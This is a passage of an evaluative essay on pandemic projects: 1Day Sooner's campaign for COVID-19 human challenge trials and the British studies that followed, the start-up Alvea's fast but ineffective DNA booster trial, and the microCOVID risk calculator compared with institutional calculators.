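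The list eventually grew to nearly 40,000 people. Signing only expressed interest, but the list made it hard to argue that nobody would volunteer. The group also organized open letters, sought support in Congress, and put forward volunteers to speak to journalists. Its research team worked on the science, and *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues, 2021) set out ways such trials might help. Another paper, sponsored by 1Day Sooner, reported a survey of people who had signed up, which found that they were not motivated by money and did not have a poor grasp of the risks.

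Open Philanthropy gave 1Day Sooner $500,000 within two months of the group's founding. Open Philanthropy's *1Day Sooner — General Support (May 2020)* (2020) briefly explains that challenge trials need fewer people and much less time than standard ones, and that the group hoped to lay the groundwork for them. Open Philanthropy gave another $600,000 that November. Its later grants of $2 million in 2021, $1 million in 2023 and $3 million in 2025, listed in *1Day Sooner — General Support (2025)* (2025), brought the total to $7.1 million. By then the group was working on many other diseases. According to 1Day Sooner's *Make a Donation*, it accepts no money from commercial vaccine manufacturers.

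The campaign was cheap. The tax filings in ProPublica's *1 Day Sooner Inc* show that the organization spent about $640,000 in 2020 and $1.1 million in 2021, so its COVID-19 work in those two years cost at most about $1.7 million. Operation Warp Speed had committed about 7,500 times as much by the end of 2020. If 1Day Sooner had brought a vaccine forward by one day, it would have been one of the best uses of money of the pandemic.

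### What the British researchers found

The proposal made little headway in the US, but scientists in Britain took it up. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London led the study, working with hVIVO, a research company experienced in challenge trials. An ethics committee approved the study in February 2021, and *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that volunteers entered between 6 March and 8 July. The 36 volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 30, and had no known history of infection or vaccination.

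Alastair Fraser-Urquhart, a biomedical student who also worked for 1Day Sooner, was one of them. He told Freethink that he lay on his back with his head over the edge of a table while researchers in sealed hoods dripped the virus into his nose. Every volunteer received the same dose, the smallest the laboratory could measure reliably. As a precaution, the team assigned six of the early volunteers to receive the antiviral drug remdesivir before they showed any need for it.

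The researchers excluded two volunteers from the main analysis because they had developed antibodies between recruitment and exposure to the virus. Of the other 34 volunteers, 18 (53%) developed a lasting infection. Most of the 18 had mild symptoms and none became seriously unwell, according to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*. By day 28 the team could no longer find live virus in anyone.

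Chiu had not expected so small a dose to infect so many people, or the infection to develop so quickly. On average, the virus was detectable in the nose or throat by the second day. He contrasted this with earlier estimates of about five days for the incubation period, though those usually count the days until symptoms appear, not until the virus is detectable. The finding is still useful for quarantine rules, because it means people can start spreading the virus well before they feel ill. Volunteers with no symptoms released as much virus as those with many. But these results come from 18 infections in young, healthy adults, so they provide very little evidence about older people.

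The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2022, a year after the first infection. Researchers still use the samples because they cover the first hours of infection, which nobody can study in ordinary life without knowing who is about to catch a virus. *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a report from a scientific meeting, describes some volunteers in whom the virus unexpectedly showed up in isolated tests and then vanished, without symptoms or antibodies. Most studies of natural infection would have missed these people.

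This was good science, but the team had not tested a vaccine. It had completed step 2 of the route Eyal and colleagues proposed.

### The volunteers whom Oxford could not infect

A second British team, at Oxford, tried to infect people who had already had COVID-19. By then this was the more useful experiment, because few people without immunity were left. The results are in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024).

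The Oxford team began in May 2021 with the virus and dose that Imperial had used, and aimed to find a dose that would infect half the volunteers. When the first dose failed, they raised it tenfold four times, to 10,000 times the Imperial dose. Even at the highest dose, none of the 36 volunteers developed a lasting infection. Five had brief infections, and they had started with lower antibody levels than the rest. There were no serious adverse events.

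Part of the difficulty was that the volunteers given higher doses of the virus were also more immune to it. Nobody in the lowest-dose group had been vaccinated, but Britain was vaccinating so quickly that the team soon struggled to find unvaccinated people. Seven of the eight volunteers in the highest-dose group had already had three vaccine shots.

After leaving quarantine, 14 of the 36 participants caught the Omicron variant in ordinary life. The laboratory strain predated the Alpha variant of late 2020, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that challenge studies would need newer variants. A vaccine trial can't work unless people on the placebo get infected, and over 99% of the British population now had antibodies. But every new variant needs a new batch of clinical-grade virus. Kathryn Edwards and Kathleen Neuzil, two American vaccine researchers, warned in *Nature Medicine* that these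 batches would be expensive and perhaps slow to make.

### Whether an earlier start would have helped

By January 2021, when Fraser-Urquhart went to London for his medical tests, regulators had already authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, and Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccines, so the challenge studies could not have made any of them available sooner. Weijer called the effort "a damp squib". He thought its supporters had underestimated how long it takes to prepare a strain of virus and find the right dose, and that this delay made challenge trials the wrong tool for COVID-19 and perhaps for new viruses in general.

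Fraser-Urquhart blamed the delay on "ethical hand-wringing", which he thought had minimized the study's benefits and maximized its risk. He is clearly right that delay reduced the benefits. His claim about risk is more doubtful, since doctors knew far more about the disease in March 2021 than a year earlier.

Ethics review can't explain the whole delay. Eyal and colleagues had allowed several weeks for the preparatory studies with volunteers. After the committee had approved the study and the laboratory had made the virus, Imperial took four months just to infect its 36 volunteers. A bolder team might have gone faster, especially with so many people willing to take part, but it would have had to do everything much faster to be ready for the first vaccines.

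The dates give a rough upper limit on what an early start could have achieved. About five months passed between the start of the first large American trials and the first emergency authorizations. Suppose a laboratory had made the virus and found the right dose by the day those trials began. The challenge trial might then have taken a month or two, since researchers would have had to wait for the vaccine to work before infecting the volunteers. The safety study would have needed several more months, though part of it could have overlapped with the challenge trial. On these assumptions, the vaccines might have arrived a month or two earlier, or no earlier at all.

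Authorizing vaccines even a month earlier would have been very valuable, because thousands of people were dying every day that winter. But the FDA would have had to drop its requirement for phase 3 results. Doses were also scarce for months after authorization, so an earlier decision would have released only the doses made by then.

Phase 3 was quick because governments paid for very large trials. Eyal and colleagues had pictured trials of several thousand people, but the companies recruited tens of thousands. In the invented example above, raising the placebo group from 3,000 to 15,000 cuts the wait for 100 cases from well over a year to a little more than three months. Government funding therefore achieved much of the speedup that 1Day Sooner had hoped to get by deliberately infecting volunteers.

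Nobody could count on this in April 2020. If lockdowns had driven infections down that autumn, even very large trials might have taken a long time to produce results, and a working challenge trial would have been extremely useful. So the campaign may have been a sensible bet that didn't work out. 1Day Sooner later admitted that it "may have been wrong" about COVID-19, and that the challenge studies had not yet meaningfully reduced harm from the disease.

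The argument for preparing before the next pandemic is stronger. Euzebiusz Jamrozik, an Oxford researcher who has written on the ethics of challenge studies, wants permanent staff and quarantine units that can study respiratory viruses between emergencies. A trained team with empty beds and an agreed protocol would save months. The team would still have to grow the new virus and find a safe dose, the steps Weijer thinks take too long.

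### Who persuaded Britain

In an undated grant request, 1Day Sooner and the Institute for Progress, a research and advocacy group, said that 1Day Sooner's work had "helped lead to challenge studies in the UK". They cited press coverage but didn't say which decision 1Day Sooner had influenced, or how.

Chiu's account doesn't mention campaigners. He said that in early 2020 the government's Vaccine Taskforce had commissioned a group of institutions to build the capability, according to the *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The Taskforce was a small team of officials and industry experts whose main job was to secure vaccines for Britain. It launched on 17 April 2020, less than three weeks after Eyal and colleagues published their paper, so "early 2020" must be a little imprecise. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025), given to the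 national COVID-19 inquiry by the Taskforce's chair from May 2020, lists the seven headline goals she set for the team that June. None of them mentions challenge trials. The studies were probably a sideline for the Taskforce, which makes it harder to tell who suggested them.

Britain also had its own reasons to be interested. Peter Smith, one of the three scientists behind the proposal, worked in London. hVIVO was also based there, and its chief scientist was already calling for a debate on the ethics in April 2020. 1Day Sooner had its headquarters and its congressional contacts in the US, but no COVID-19 challenge study took place there. If the campaign had been decisive, it should have done at least as well at home. It most likely helped a little in Britain by showing that volunteers existed and making the idea look less outlandish, but the British would probably have gone ahead without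 it.

The group had more influence on the debate about who should decide. Before 2020, the people arguing over challenge trials were mostly scientists and ethicists, and volunteers had no organization to speak for them. 1Day Sooner gave them one. Although it supported the researchers, it also pressed the British team to publish the study's protocol in March 2021, as the first volunteers were entering quarantine. Jamrozik thinks this level of organization among participants is new. Volunteers in Malawi have since pushed for challenge studies of tuberculosis.

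### Hepatitis C and the years since

After COVID-19, 1Day Sooner turned to hepatitis C, for which challenge trials are much easier to justify. The virus spreads mainly through shared needles and slowly damages the liver. It may kill as many as 542,000 people a year, and there is no vaccine. But drugs cure 95–99% of patients within two or three months, so a challenge study meets the standard that a COVID-19 study did not meet in 2020. According to 1Day Sooner, many experts who had opposed deliberately infecting people with the coronavirus support doing so with hepatitis C.

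The wait for natural infections is also far longer. The last ordinary trial of a hepatitis C vaccine ran from 2013 to 2019 and recorded 28 cases. No government is likely to shorten the wait by recruiting tens of thousands of people who inject drugs. 1Day Sooner's *Hepatitis C Open Letter* suggests that once a challenge study is in place, researchers could test each further vaccine in as little as a year.

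A paper the group commissioned estimated that testing three hepatitis C vaccines in challenge trials would, in expectation, prevent 185,000 infections and save 370,000 years of life, or more than 1,000 years for each of about 300 volunteers. This estimate averages over success and failure, and the benefit depends heavily on whether any vaccine works. None may, because the virus mutates so readily. Most of the benefit would arrive decades later, because hepatitis C takes so long to kill.

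Progress has been slow despite this much support. In 2023 the group expected the first studies to begin in Canada and Britain in the first half of 2024, and a vaccine to reach a challenge trial about five years later if all went well. It thought accepting slightly more risk at various points could save up to 900 days. In November 2025, 1Day Sooner reported that nobody was yet testing a hepatitis C vaccine in humans, though trials of one candidate would probably start soon.

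In 2025 the group also launched what it calls a Cooperative Participant Organization, which supports research teams running valuable trials on infectious diseases. Its work with such teams had focused on hepatitis C and now also covers gut infections, parasites and other liver diseases. The expansion left too few staff to work on hepatitis C vaccines.

1Day Sooner thought it was missing a good opportunity as a result. NIH spends a great deal on HIV vaccines, which have proved extremely hard to develop and have become less urgent since regulators approved lenacapavir, a highly effective preventive drug. Many people with HIV also have hepatitis C. NIH had planned a workshop on hepatitis C challenge studies for HIV researchers and officials, but it fell through after the change of administration and staff cuts at the agency. 1Day Sooner hoped to host the workshop itself in 2026 and asked donors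 for $50,000 to $200,000 to pay someone to run the project. It thought this could lead NIH to move more than $10 million into hepatitis C vaccines, at least 50 times the donors' contribution.

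## Alvea, the start-up that took a vaccine to trial in 174 days

Alvea, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to make a vaccine itself rather than persuade others to test vaccines faster, as 1Day Sooner did. Four people founded it in the winter of 2021–22. Grigory Khimulya and Kyle Fish already had a company, Telis Bioscience, that used AI to design antibodies. Ethan Alley had trained at the MIT Media Lab, and Cate Hall was a former lawyer who had once been the top-ranked woman in professional poker. They announced the project on 16 February 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. By then they had a team of 35 and a plan for a three-month sprint.

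Alvea got its vaccine into a human trial in about six months, which is very fast for a new firm. But the vaccine produced no clear rise in antibodies, and the company closed in 2023.

### A booster that could sit on a shelf

When Alvea designed its vaccine, more than 60% of people worldwide had received at least one COVID-19 shot, but only 13.7% of people in low-income countries had (Schons, Odendahl and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and immunogenicity of DNA omicron booster Alveavax-v1.2*). The mRNA vaccines were expensive, scarce and hard to keep cold in transit to remote clinics. The founders expected the versions updated for Omicron to reach poor countries late, if at all.

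They chose a DNA vaccine. Its active ingredient is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, which carries the gene for the virus's spike protein. After the injection, some of the patient's cells take the plasmid into the nucleus, copy the gene into mRNA and use the mRNA to make the protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. An mRNA vaccine delivers the mRNA directly. The company's launch announcement in American Pharmaceutical Review, *Alvea Launches Scalable, Shelf-Stable DNA Vaccine Development against New SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, stresses that DNA keeps at room temperature and that factories around the world can already produce plasmids. Alvea's product was just a plasmid in salt water, and it stayed stable for at least six months without refrigeration.

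The extra step is also the main weakness. mRNA only has to get inside a cell, but DNA also has to enter the nucleus, and very little of it does when injected with an ordinary needle. The cells therefore make little spike protein, and the immune system reacts weakly. Other developers had tried to get more DNA into cells with needle-free injectors or short electric pulses, and had given as many as three doses. One such vaccine, ZyCoV-D, had emergency authorization in India. Even so, Schons and colleagues concede that the antibody responses to DNA vaccines had been small.

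Alvea gave its vaccine as a single dose, using ordinary needles because every clinic has them. It bet that a weak vaccine might be enough for people who already had some immunity from an earlier shot or infection. This was reasonable to test, since nobody had yet reported a human trial of a DNA booster for COVID-19.

It was less clear how much a shelf-stable vaccine would help. In February 2022 John Nkengasong, then director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said that Africa's main problem was no longer a shortage of doses but difficult logistics and people's reluctance to have the shot. Alvea's vaccine could have eased the logistics but not the reluctance.

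### Where the time went

In an informal poll, many of Alvea's advisers estimated that it takes about five years to get from an idea to an application for a human trial. In Statecraft's *How to Speedrun a New Drug Application*, Khimulya explains how the company did it faster. Large drug companies usually give animal testing, manufacturing and trial design to separate departments, which work one after another and are responsible for many drugs. Alvea, with one drug and one small team, ran the steps in parallel and kept moving people to whichever step was holding up the application.

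The team worked towards a single goal, to submit the application in South Africa before 18 March 2022 if the animal results were good. It had chosen the country early, because national rules determine which animal tests a developer must run, how it must make the drug and which documents it can send later. Once the team knew the country, it could stop preparing for requirements that did not apply there.

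Alvea considered at least ten jurisdictions, shortlisted Australia, Canada and South Africa, and settled on South Africa. It wanted clear rules, a quick review, a respected regulator and suitable volunteers. Khimulya found South Africa's regulators willing to relax a guideline when the team had a good scientific reason. The choice of country can matter a lot. In Australia, for example, a first human trial needs an ethics committee's approval but no full review by the national regulator, and the developer can supply its manufacturing certificate after applying. A former Alvea employee with 15 years in the industry thought more American companies should run their first trials there.

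Going abroad has drawbacks. A critic who had worked at Pfizer said that American and European regulators give more useful advice on later trials, and that some countries' agencies apply guidelines more rigidly because they lack the expertise to judge exceptions. He also noted that Pfizer and Moderna regularly got new mRNA vaccines into American trials within about two months, so the US was not always slow. Alvea gave up little because it wasn't aiming at the American market. A company aiming at that market would have had to weigh the months saved against possible regulatory trouble later.

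Khimulya said that most firms compare three to five suppliers and pick one, whereas Alvea tried to find every supplier in the world that could do the job. It hired several at once for important work and dropped those that disappointed it, even during the trial. The first manufacturers it asked for plasmids quoted two years, and another offered to try in one. Alvea redesigned the process with that supplier, mostly by using the supplier's standard method instead of a custom one, and had the plasmids in just over two months.

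When no supplier was fast enough, the team did the work itself. It wrote the trial protocol, made some of the starting material for manufacturing and built a tissue-culture laboratory in a few weeks. It also automated the signing of confidentiality agreements, which could otherwise take two weeks per supplier.

Khimulya's most quoted claim is that the team wrote its trial application in 48 hours instead of the usual four months. The four-month figure comes from remarks by a few FDA experts, and he had not found solid statistics. The 48 hours cover only the writing, which followed weeks of work on the data that went into the application.

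### How fast it really was

Schons and colleagues count 174 days from Alvea's founding to the start of its trial. Screening of volunteers began on 30 June 2022, so they must date the founding to about 7 January. But the founders wrote in their February announcement that the project was 60 days old, which puts its start in mid-December and makes the total about 194 days. The company's claim of "less than six months" is true only with the January date. In its launch announcement, the company had hoped to start human trials as early as March.

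Alvea's record is among companies that started from nothing. Pfizer and Moderna were faster in 2020, taking about two months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to a trial, but they had their own vaccine technology, large staffs and plenty of money. Alvea saved time by borrowing from ZyCoV-D, which already had a safety record. Allowing for that, and after colleagues searched a trial registry for faster programmes, the former employee still ranked Alvea among the fastest 0.1% of drug programmes of the past 35 years, and there is no good reason to doubt that it was very quick.

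### A trial in which nothing went up

The trial enrolled 130 healthy adults at seven sites in South Africa. All had received one dose of the Janssen vaccine and no other COVID-19 vaccine. A computer assigned them at random to one of four versions of Alvea's booster or to a second Janssen shot. The participants and clinic staff knew which vaccine each person received, but the laboratory staff who measured the antibodies did not.

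| Group | People | Average antibody level at the start | Level on day 28 as a multiple of the start (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvea, 0.5 mg into the skin | 20 | 556 | 1.15 (0.72 to 1.83) |
| Alvea, 2 mg into the skin | 40 | 562 | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.33) |
| Alvea, 8 mg into the skin, as four injections | 20 | 600 | 1.01 (0.61 to 1.66) |
| Alvea, 8 mg under the skin, as one injection | 10 | 722 | 1.04 (0.41 to 2.62) |
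| Janssen booster into the muscle | 40 | 518 | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.95) |

A multiple of 1 means no change, and every interval includes 1. Raising the dose sixteenfold made no visible difference. The vaccine did appear safe. Most side effects were mild or moderate, and the investigators linked no serious illness to it.

Alvea's vaccine did not clearly raise antibodies in the trial, but neither did the Janssen booster, which doctors already knew to be effective. The trial may therefore have been unable to detect a benefit from either vaccine.

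The likely reason is that the volunteers already had so many antibodies. About 80% had caught the virus, on top of their earlier shot. Schons and colleagues note that their starting levels were similar to those Pfizer had found in people after its own Omicron booster. The comparison is loose, because Pfizer used a different kind of test and looked for antibodies against a different subvariant. Other studies also found that boosters raise antibodies much less in people who have had the virus.

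The 25 volunteers with no sign of earlier infection started with lower levels, which seemed to rise a little more in the low-dose and Janssen groups. That fits the explanation, but 25 people across five groups are too few to establish much. Choosing South Africa for speed may have made the problem worse, though volunteers without immunity were scarce in many places by then. The Oxford team running challenge trials in Britain had the same problem.

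The trial makes a large antibody response unlikely in people like the participants. For the 2 mg dose, the upper end of the interval is a rise of one third. Alvea had designed its booster for people who already had some immunity, so a weak response in this group was discouraging even if the vaccine might have worked better in others. The vaccine had produced antibodies in mice, but the trial did not show the same success in people.

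Antibodies are one part of immunity, and the vaccine could also have strengthened the T cells that kill infected cells. The trial's protocol listed the T-cell response as something to explore, but the team never measured it. Only one participant had a recorded COVID-19 infection during the study, so the trial can't show whether the booster prevented illness.

Schons (2023) put the full data online in November 2023 as *Phase I clinical trial dataset*, including each participant's results. The paper followed in the journal *iScience* two years later. This was unusually open for a company that had already closed, and it lets other researchers check the disappointing result.

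### The search for a second product

Alvea had begun looking for other products in May 2022, before its first volunteer entered the trial. New variants were arriving too quickly for it to keep up. The FDA had also created a faster route for updated versions of the existing mRNA vaccines, which made it harder for a newcomer to sell a vaccine. In its closing announcement, Alvea said it dropped its first vaccine during the trial's follow-up period.

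That August the company started a second sprint, to develop a COVID-19 vaccine that people could inhale at home, needed no refrigeration and would work against many variants. It hoped to apply for a human trial in about four months. Two of the three main technologies showed some promise in experiments, but none was ready to test in people. Khimulya concluded that Alvea's methods worked well for taking a proven idea through testing but badly for uncertain early science, which is very hard to do on schedule.

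Other developers have continued with DNA vaccines. Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge spin-out that has published a first human trial of its DNA vaccine. Alvea had failed to keep up with new variants, and DIOSynVax avoids that problem by designing its vaccine to protect against a whole family of coronaviruses.

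Around the end of 2022, philanthropic money for projects like Alvea and venture capital for young biotech companies both became scarce. Alvea had been slow to cut costs after its first sprint, and it laid off staff in two rounds. Its unusual ownership structure, which the founders had set up in a hurry, made it harder to raise more money.

Alvea then tried to sell its speed as a service to other biotech companies. It pitched to more than 50, completed two pilot projects and lined up one customer for a full programme. On paper, the pilots suggested it could save other firms 12 to 15 months. But the executives decided the business would take too long to do much good and might never earn enough. Fish was fairly optimistic about the commercial prospects but worried that the new business would occupy a team that could do something better. The executives closed the company in 2023 and returned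 the remaining money to investors, which is rare for a project with charitable aims.

Much of the money had come from Open Philanthropy. Its *Alvea — DNA Vaccine Platform* lists a $5 million investment in May 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alvea — Drug Development Acceleration (October 2022)* lists another $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy also contributed indirectly through the Good Forever Foundation, which received $4.9 million in February 2022 and put most of it into Alvea, according to Open Philanthropy's *Good Forever — Regranting for Biosecurity Projects*. Together these come to between $8.7 million and $11.2 million, at least five times what 1Day Sooner spent in 2020 and 2021. Alvea had other backers too, and its closing announcement doesn't give the amount it raised or gave back.

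### Whether the failure was foreseeable

The critic from Pfizer, who worked in vaccine manufacturing, admired Alvea's speed but thought its first project was a poor choice. COVID-19 vaccines were among the least neglected causes, with billions of dollars already behind them. Pfizer had announced an Omicron vaccine in December 2021 and was due to start testing it in January. Its original vaccine had taken about eight months to get from first trial to authorization, so an updated booster by September 2022 was predictable. The weakness of plasmid vaccines was also well known. He thought a team with more experienced people would have seen these problems, but that anyone with a mortgage and a child would find it hard to join such a short, risky project.

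Maximilian Schons, the first author of the trial paper, replied that the team had known about both problems and had not planned to take Pfizer's customers. As far as he could tell, nobody else was developing a booster suited to poorer countries, and nobody knew whether a plasmid would be good enough as one. He pointed to the AstraZeneca vaccine, which was less effective than the mRNA vaccines but by one estimate saved more lives because more people could get it.

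Schons is right that a cheap, sturdy vaccine can do more good than a better one that never arrives. But it still has to work reasonably well, and it was optimistic to expect that from a single injection of plain DNA. His reply is also hard to reconcile with the company's own reasons for stopping. If Alvea wanted to serve only the countries that mRNA vaccines did not reach, faster American approval of those vaccines should not have mattered so much. Perhaps it needed sales in richer countries to pay for the rest.

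The two largely agreed about experience. Schons thought more experienced staff could have prevented many of the early mistakes, in both research and operations. The team's inexperience probably helped in one way, because the team kept questioning timelines that veterans accepted, but it had much less reason to question what veterans knew about the biology.

### Where the people went

Fish thought Alvea's greatest long-term effect might come from what its staff learned. About 50 people worked there, many of them early in their careers, and some became managers in just over a year. The later careers of a few employees give this idea some support.

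The clearest case is Brian Wang, Alvea's former head of research and development. When the company closed, he took a large part of its science team into a new nonprofit, Panoplia Laboratories. Its first project, which it expected to cost just $300,000, was to develop medicines that people could take to prevent most viral respiratory infections. Wang now directs a £57 million programme with much the same aim at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Sustained Viral Resilience* lists 11 teams that the programme supports. If Alvea helped Wang reach this position, that help could matter more than the vaccine.

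Panoplia moved into AI safety. It is now called Active Site (METR, 2026) and studies whether AI could help people misuse biology. In its largest experiment, which ran from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time.

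The question was pressing because models were already beating most virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems. Yet Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that only 5% of the people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people completed all three core tasks that the trial could rule out only a large effect, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested.

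This work was useful, and Alvea's experience of running a trial may have influenced it. But none of the paper's 12 authors is among the authors or the many people thanked in Alvea's trial paper. By 2026 the organization's history may have been the main link between this work and the trial.

Others moved into AI more directly. Fish joined the AI company Anthropic in September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. He works on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and MATS's *Kyle Fish* lists him as the company's model welfare lead. Schons's website, *Technical Consulting & Program Management*, features a 2025 report of 208 expert proposals for reducing AI risks. Hall became chief executive of the Astera Institute, a large private foundation, according to Astera's *Cate Hall*. Her later author biography on ElevenReader describes that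 job in the past tense.

These are impressive careers, but they belong to four of the company's most senior or visible people, who might all have done well without Alvea. Wang had a doctorate in chemistry and had worked at MIT. Fish had already helped to found one company, and Hall had succeeded in two very different professions. It would be more informative to compare the later careers of the junior staff, who had the most to learn, with those of similar people who spent 2022 elsewhere.

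## microCOVID and other personal risk calculators

Before vaccines arrived, most people had to decide for themselves whether to visit a friend or get a haircut. Official advice usually told them which choice was safer, but not by how much. In August 2020 a group of volunteers in San Francisco published microCOVID, a free online calculator that gave numerical estimates of the risk of such choices. Unlike Alvea, the microCOVID Project needed neither a laboratory nor a regulator's permission, and it had no institutional funding.

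One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, with or without symptoms. The microCOVID Project borrowed the idea from the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. *We measure the riskiness of interactions in “microCOVIDs”*, a section of the project's white paper, explains that verbal labels are too imprecise. It compares calling a party "high risk" to calling a rug "expensive" when the buyer needs to know whether it costs $100 or $10,000.

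### Putting a price on a meal

The formula in the microCOVID Project's *Computing microCOVIDs* multiplies the chance that the other person is infectious by the chance that they would then infect you. The microCOVID Project's *The Basic Method of calculating Person Risk is the regional average* works out the first of these for San Francisco in late July 2020:

1. Take the cases reported in the past week, which were 749.
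2. Multiply by 6, because tests missed most infections. This gives 4,494.
3. If cases are rising, multiply again by the weekly growth, up to a limit of 2, because results arrive about a week late. San Francisco's cases were falling, so the group skipped this step.
4. Divide by the population of 880,000. The answer is 5,107 per million, or about one person in 200.

The same method gave 84 per million for Sydney, so having coffee with one San Franciscan was about as risky as having coffee with 60 Sydneysiders. The San Francisco figure seemed high even to the group, because it implied that an average resident had a 23% chance of infection in a year.

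For the second number, the microCOVID Project's *Activity Risk* starts with an hour of unmasked conversation indoors, three feet from one infected person. The group first put the chance of infection at 6%, then raised it to 9% for the Alpha variant and 14% for Delta. Users adjust this figure for their own plans:

| Change | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| You wear a surgical mask | Divide by 2 |
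| The other person wears one | Divide by 4 |
| You meet outdoors | Divide by 20 |
| You stay six feet apart | Divide by 2, and by 2 again for each further three feet, up to 12 |
| The other person doesn't talk | Divide by 5 |
| The other person shouts or sings | Multiply by 5 |

Suppose two friends have a two-hour dinner in a place where one person in 200 is infectious, or 5,000 per million. If they sit three feet apart indoors, an infected friend would have a 28% chance of passing on the virus (14% per hour for two hours). Multiplying 28% by 5,000 gives 1,400 microCOVIDs. If they eat in a park, six feet apart, the 28% falls to 0.7%, because being outdoors divides the risk by 20 and the extra distance halves it again. The dinner then carries a risk of 35 microCOVIDs, one-fortieth of the risk indoors.

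A 20-microCOVID activity repeated every week adds up to 1,040 microCOVIDs in a year, or about a 0.1% chance of infection. Addition fails for large risks. At 20,000 microCOVIDs a week, it gives a 104% chance of infection in a year, when the true figure is about 65%. The calculator therefore switched to multiplying probabilities when the total passed 10%.

The group suggested that healthy people with no vulnerable contacts limit themselves to 10,000 microCOVIDs a year (a 1% chance of infection), or about 200 a week. The indoor dinner would use seven weeks' allowance, and the dinner in the park about a sixth of one week's.

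The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* defends the 1% by comparing it with driving. By its estimate, a 1% chance of COVID-19 carries about a 0.12% chance of symptoms that last at least four months, while a year of average American driving carries a 0.11% chance of lasting injury. The two harms are not very alike, since the driving figure counts only impairments still present after five years, and drivers don't pass their injuries on to other people. The group addressed transmission better by arguing that the pandemic would stay manageable in most of the US if everyone kept to 1%.

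### A house of nine people

microCOVID began as a way to settle arguments. Benjamin Shaya, a Google software engineer who helped build it, described its history in IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science*. The residents of Ibasho, a communal house in San Francisco, locked down in March 2020 and spent the next four months negotiating what each of them could do. Every rule led to requests for exceptions, such as a trip to the dentist or a date for the housemate who had no partner. Some residents wanted to avoid the virus whatever the sacrifice, while others thought this was out of proportion to the danger.

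Catherine Olsson, an AI safety researcher, and Joshua Oreman, a software engineer, spent two months reading the scientific literature. They took much of the model from Jose-Luis Jimenez, a chemist at the University of Colorado who studied how the virus spreads through the air. None of the housemates was an expert on epidemics, though one, Sarah Dobro, was a primary care doctor.

The house agreed to keep each person's risk below 1% a year, or 10,000 microCOVIDs. Each person could use only about 3,000 of these outside the house, or 58 a week, because the rest covered the risk from their eight housemates. The group assumed that an infected housemate had a 30% chance of infecting each of the others in a week. If everyone took the same risk outside, each person's total risk would be 1 + (8 × 0.3), or 3.4, times their outside risk, and 10,000 divided by 3.4 is roughly 2,900. The group later raised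 the 30% to 40% for Delta, so newer versions of the white paper give a budget of 2,400.

Dobro wanted to show the model to her patients, and her partner started a website. In 2021 Shaya said it had about 1,400 visitors a day, and twice as many around Thanksgiving. The volunteers updated the model, adding the Alpha variant in January 2021 and vaccines in February, but worked on it much less once they were vaccinated themselves.

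Olsson later drew two lessons from the project. The first was to solve your own problem and then share the solution. The housemates had only wanted to rescue their own home, and the project grew because other people kept asking for it. The second was to work with people who think differently. Olsson belonged to the rationalist community, a movement that prizes careful and often numerical reasoning, but almost none of the other main contributors did. They pointed out that they would never use a spreadsheet and that the text had too much jargon.

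### Calculators from universities and companies

Several institutions also built calculators, and some started earlier. Mathematica, a policy research company, created 19 and Me in April 2020 (Hu and Lipman, 2020, *Updating the COVID-19 Risk Score Calculator to Reflect Recent Evidence*). Georgia Tech's event tool followed in July. Emergency doctors at Brown University had the idea for their app that month (Goldberg, Bingaman and colleagues, 2021, *MyCOVIDRisk app*). The doctors had university support and a grant from the National Institute on Aging.

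| Calculator | What the user enters | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and Me (Mathematica) | Zip code, age, sex, health conditions, and habits such as handwashing and mask-wearing | Risk of exposure, infection and severe illness for a week's behaviour |
| COVID-19 Event Risk Tool (Georgia Tech) | County and size of the gathering | Chance that at least one person there is infected |
| MyCOVIDRisk (Brown) | Place, activity, duration, and number of people with and without masks | A grade on a scale that starts at low |
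| microCOVID (volunteers) | Place, number of people, duration, distance, masks, talking and vaccination | Chance of infection, in microCOVIDs |

These tools estimated different risks. If one person in 200 is infectious, a gathering of 50 has a 22% chance of including at least one infectious person. Georgia Tech's tool would give that figure for both a crowded bar and a picnic, although the bar is much more dangerous. Mathematica's tool was more useful to a 75-year-old with heart disease, who needs to know how bad an infection might be. Of the four, microCOVID was best suited to budgeting risk, because its results were amounts that a household could add up.

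The simplest of these calculators, Georgia Tech's, reached far more people than microCOVID. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had over 16 million users by January 2022. That is an average of nearly 30,000 new users a day, about 20 times microCOVID's daily traffic.

More experts did not guarantee a larger audience or a better model. More than 150 volunteer experts built another tool, Your COVID-19 Risk, in ten weeks and translated it into 21 languages. *Collecting behavioural data across countries during pandemics* (Peters, Kwasnicka and colleagues, 2025) reports 102,909 users in the tool's first 13 months, of whom 63,850 finished the questions. The tool asked about handwashing but not about masks, because the official advice on masks was still unclear when the work began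 in March 2020. Users of Mathematica's app noticed that it sometimes gave a higher chance of entering intensive care than of entering hospital at all. This happened because the team had combined studies that used incompatible methods.

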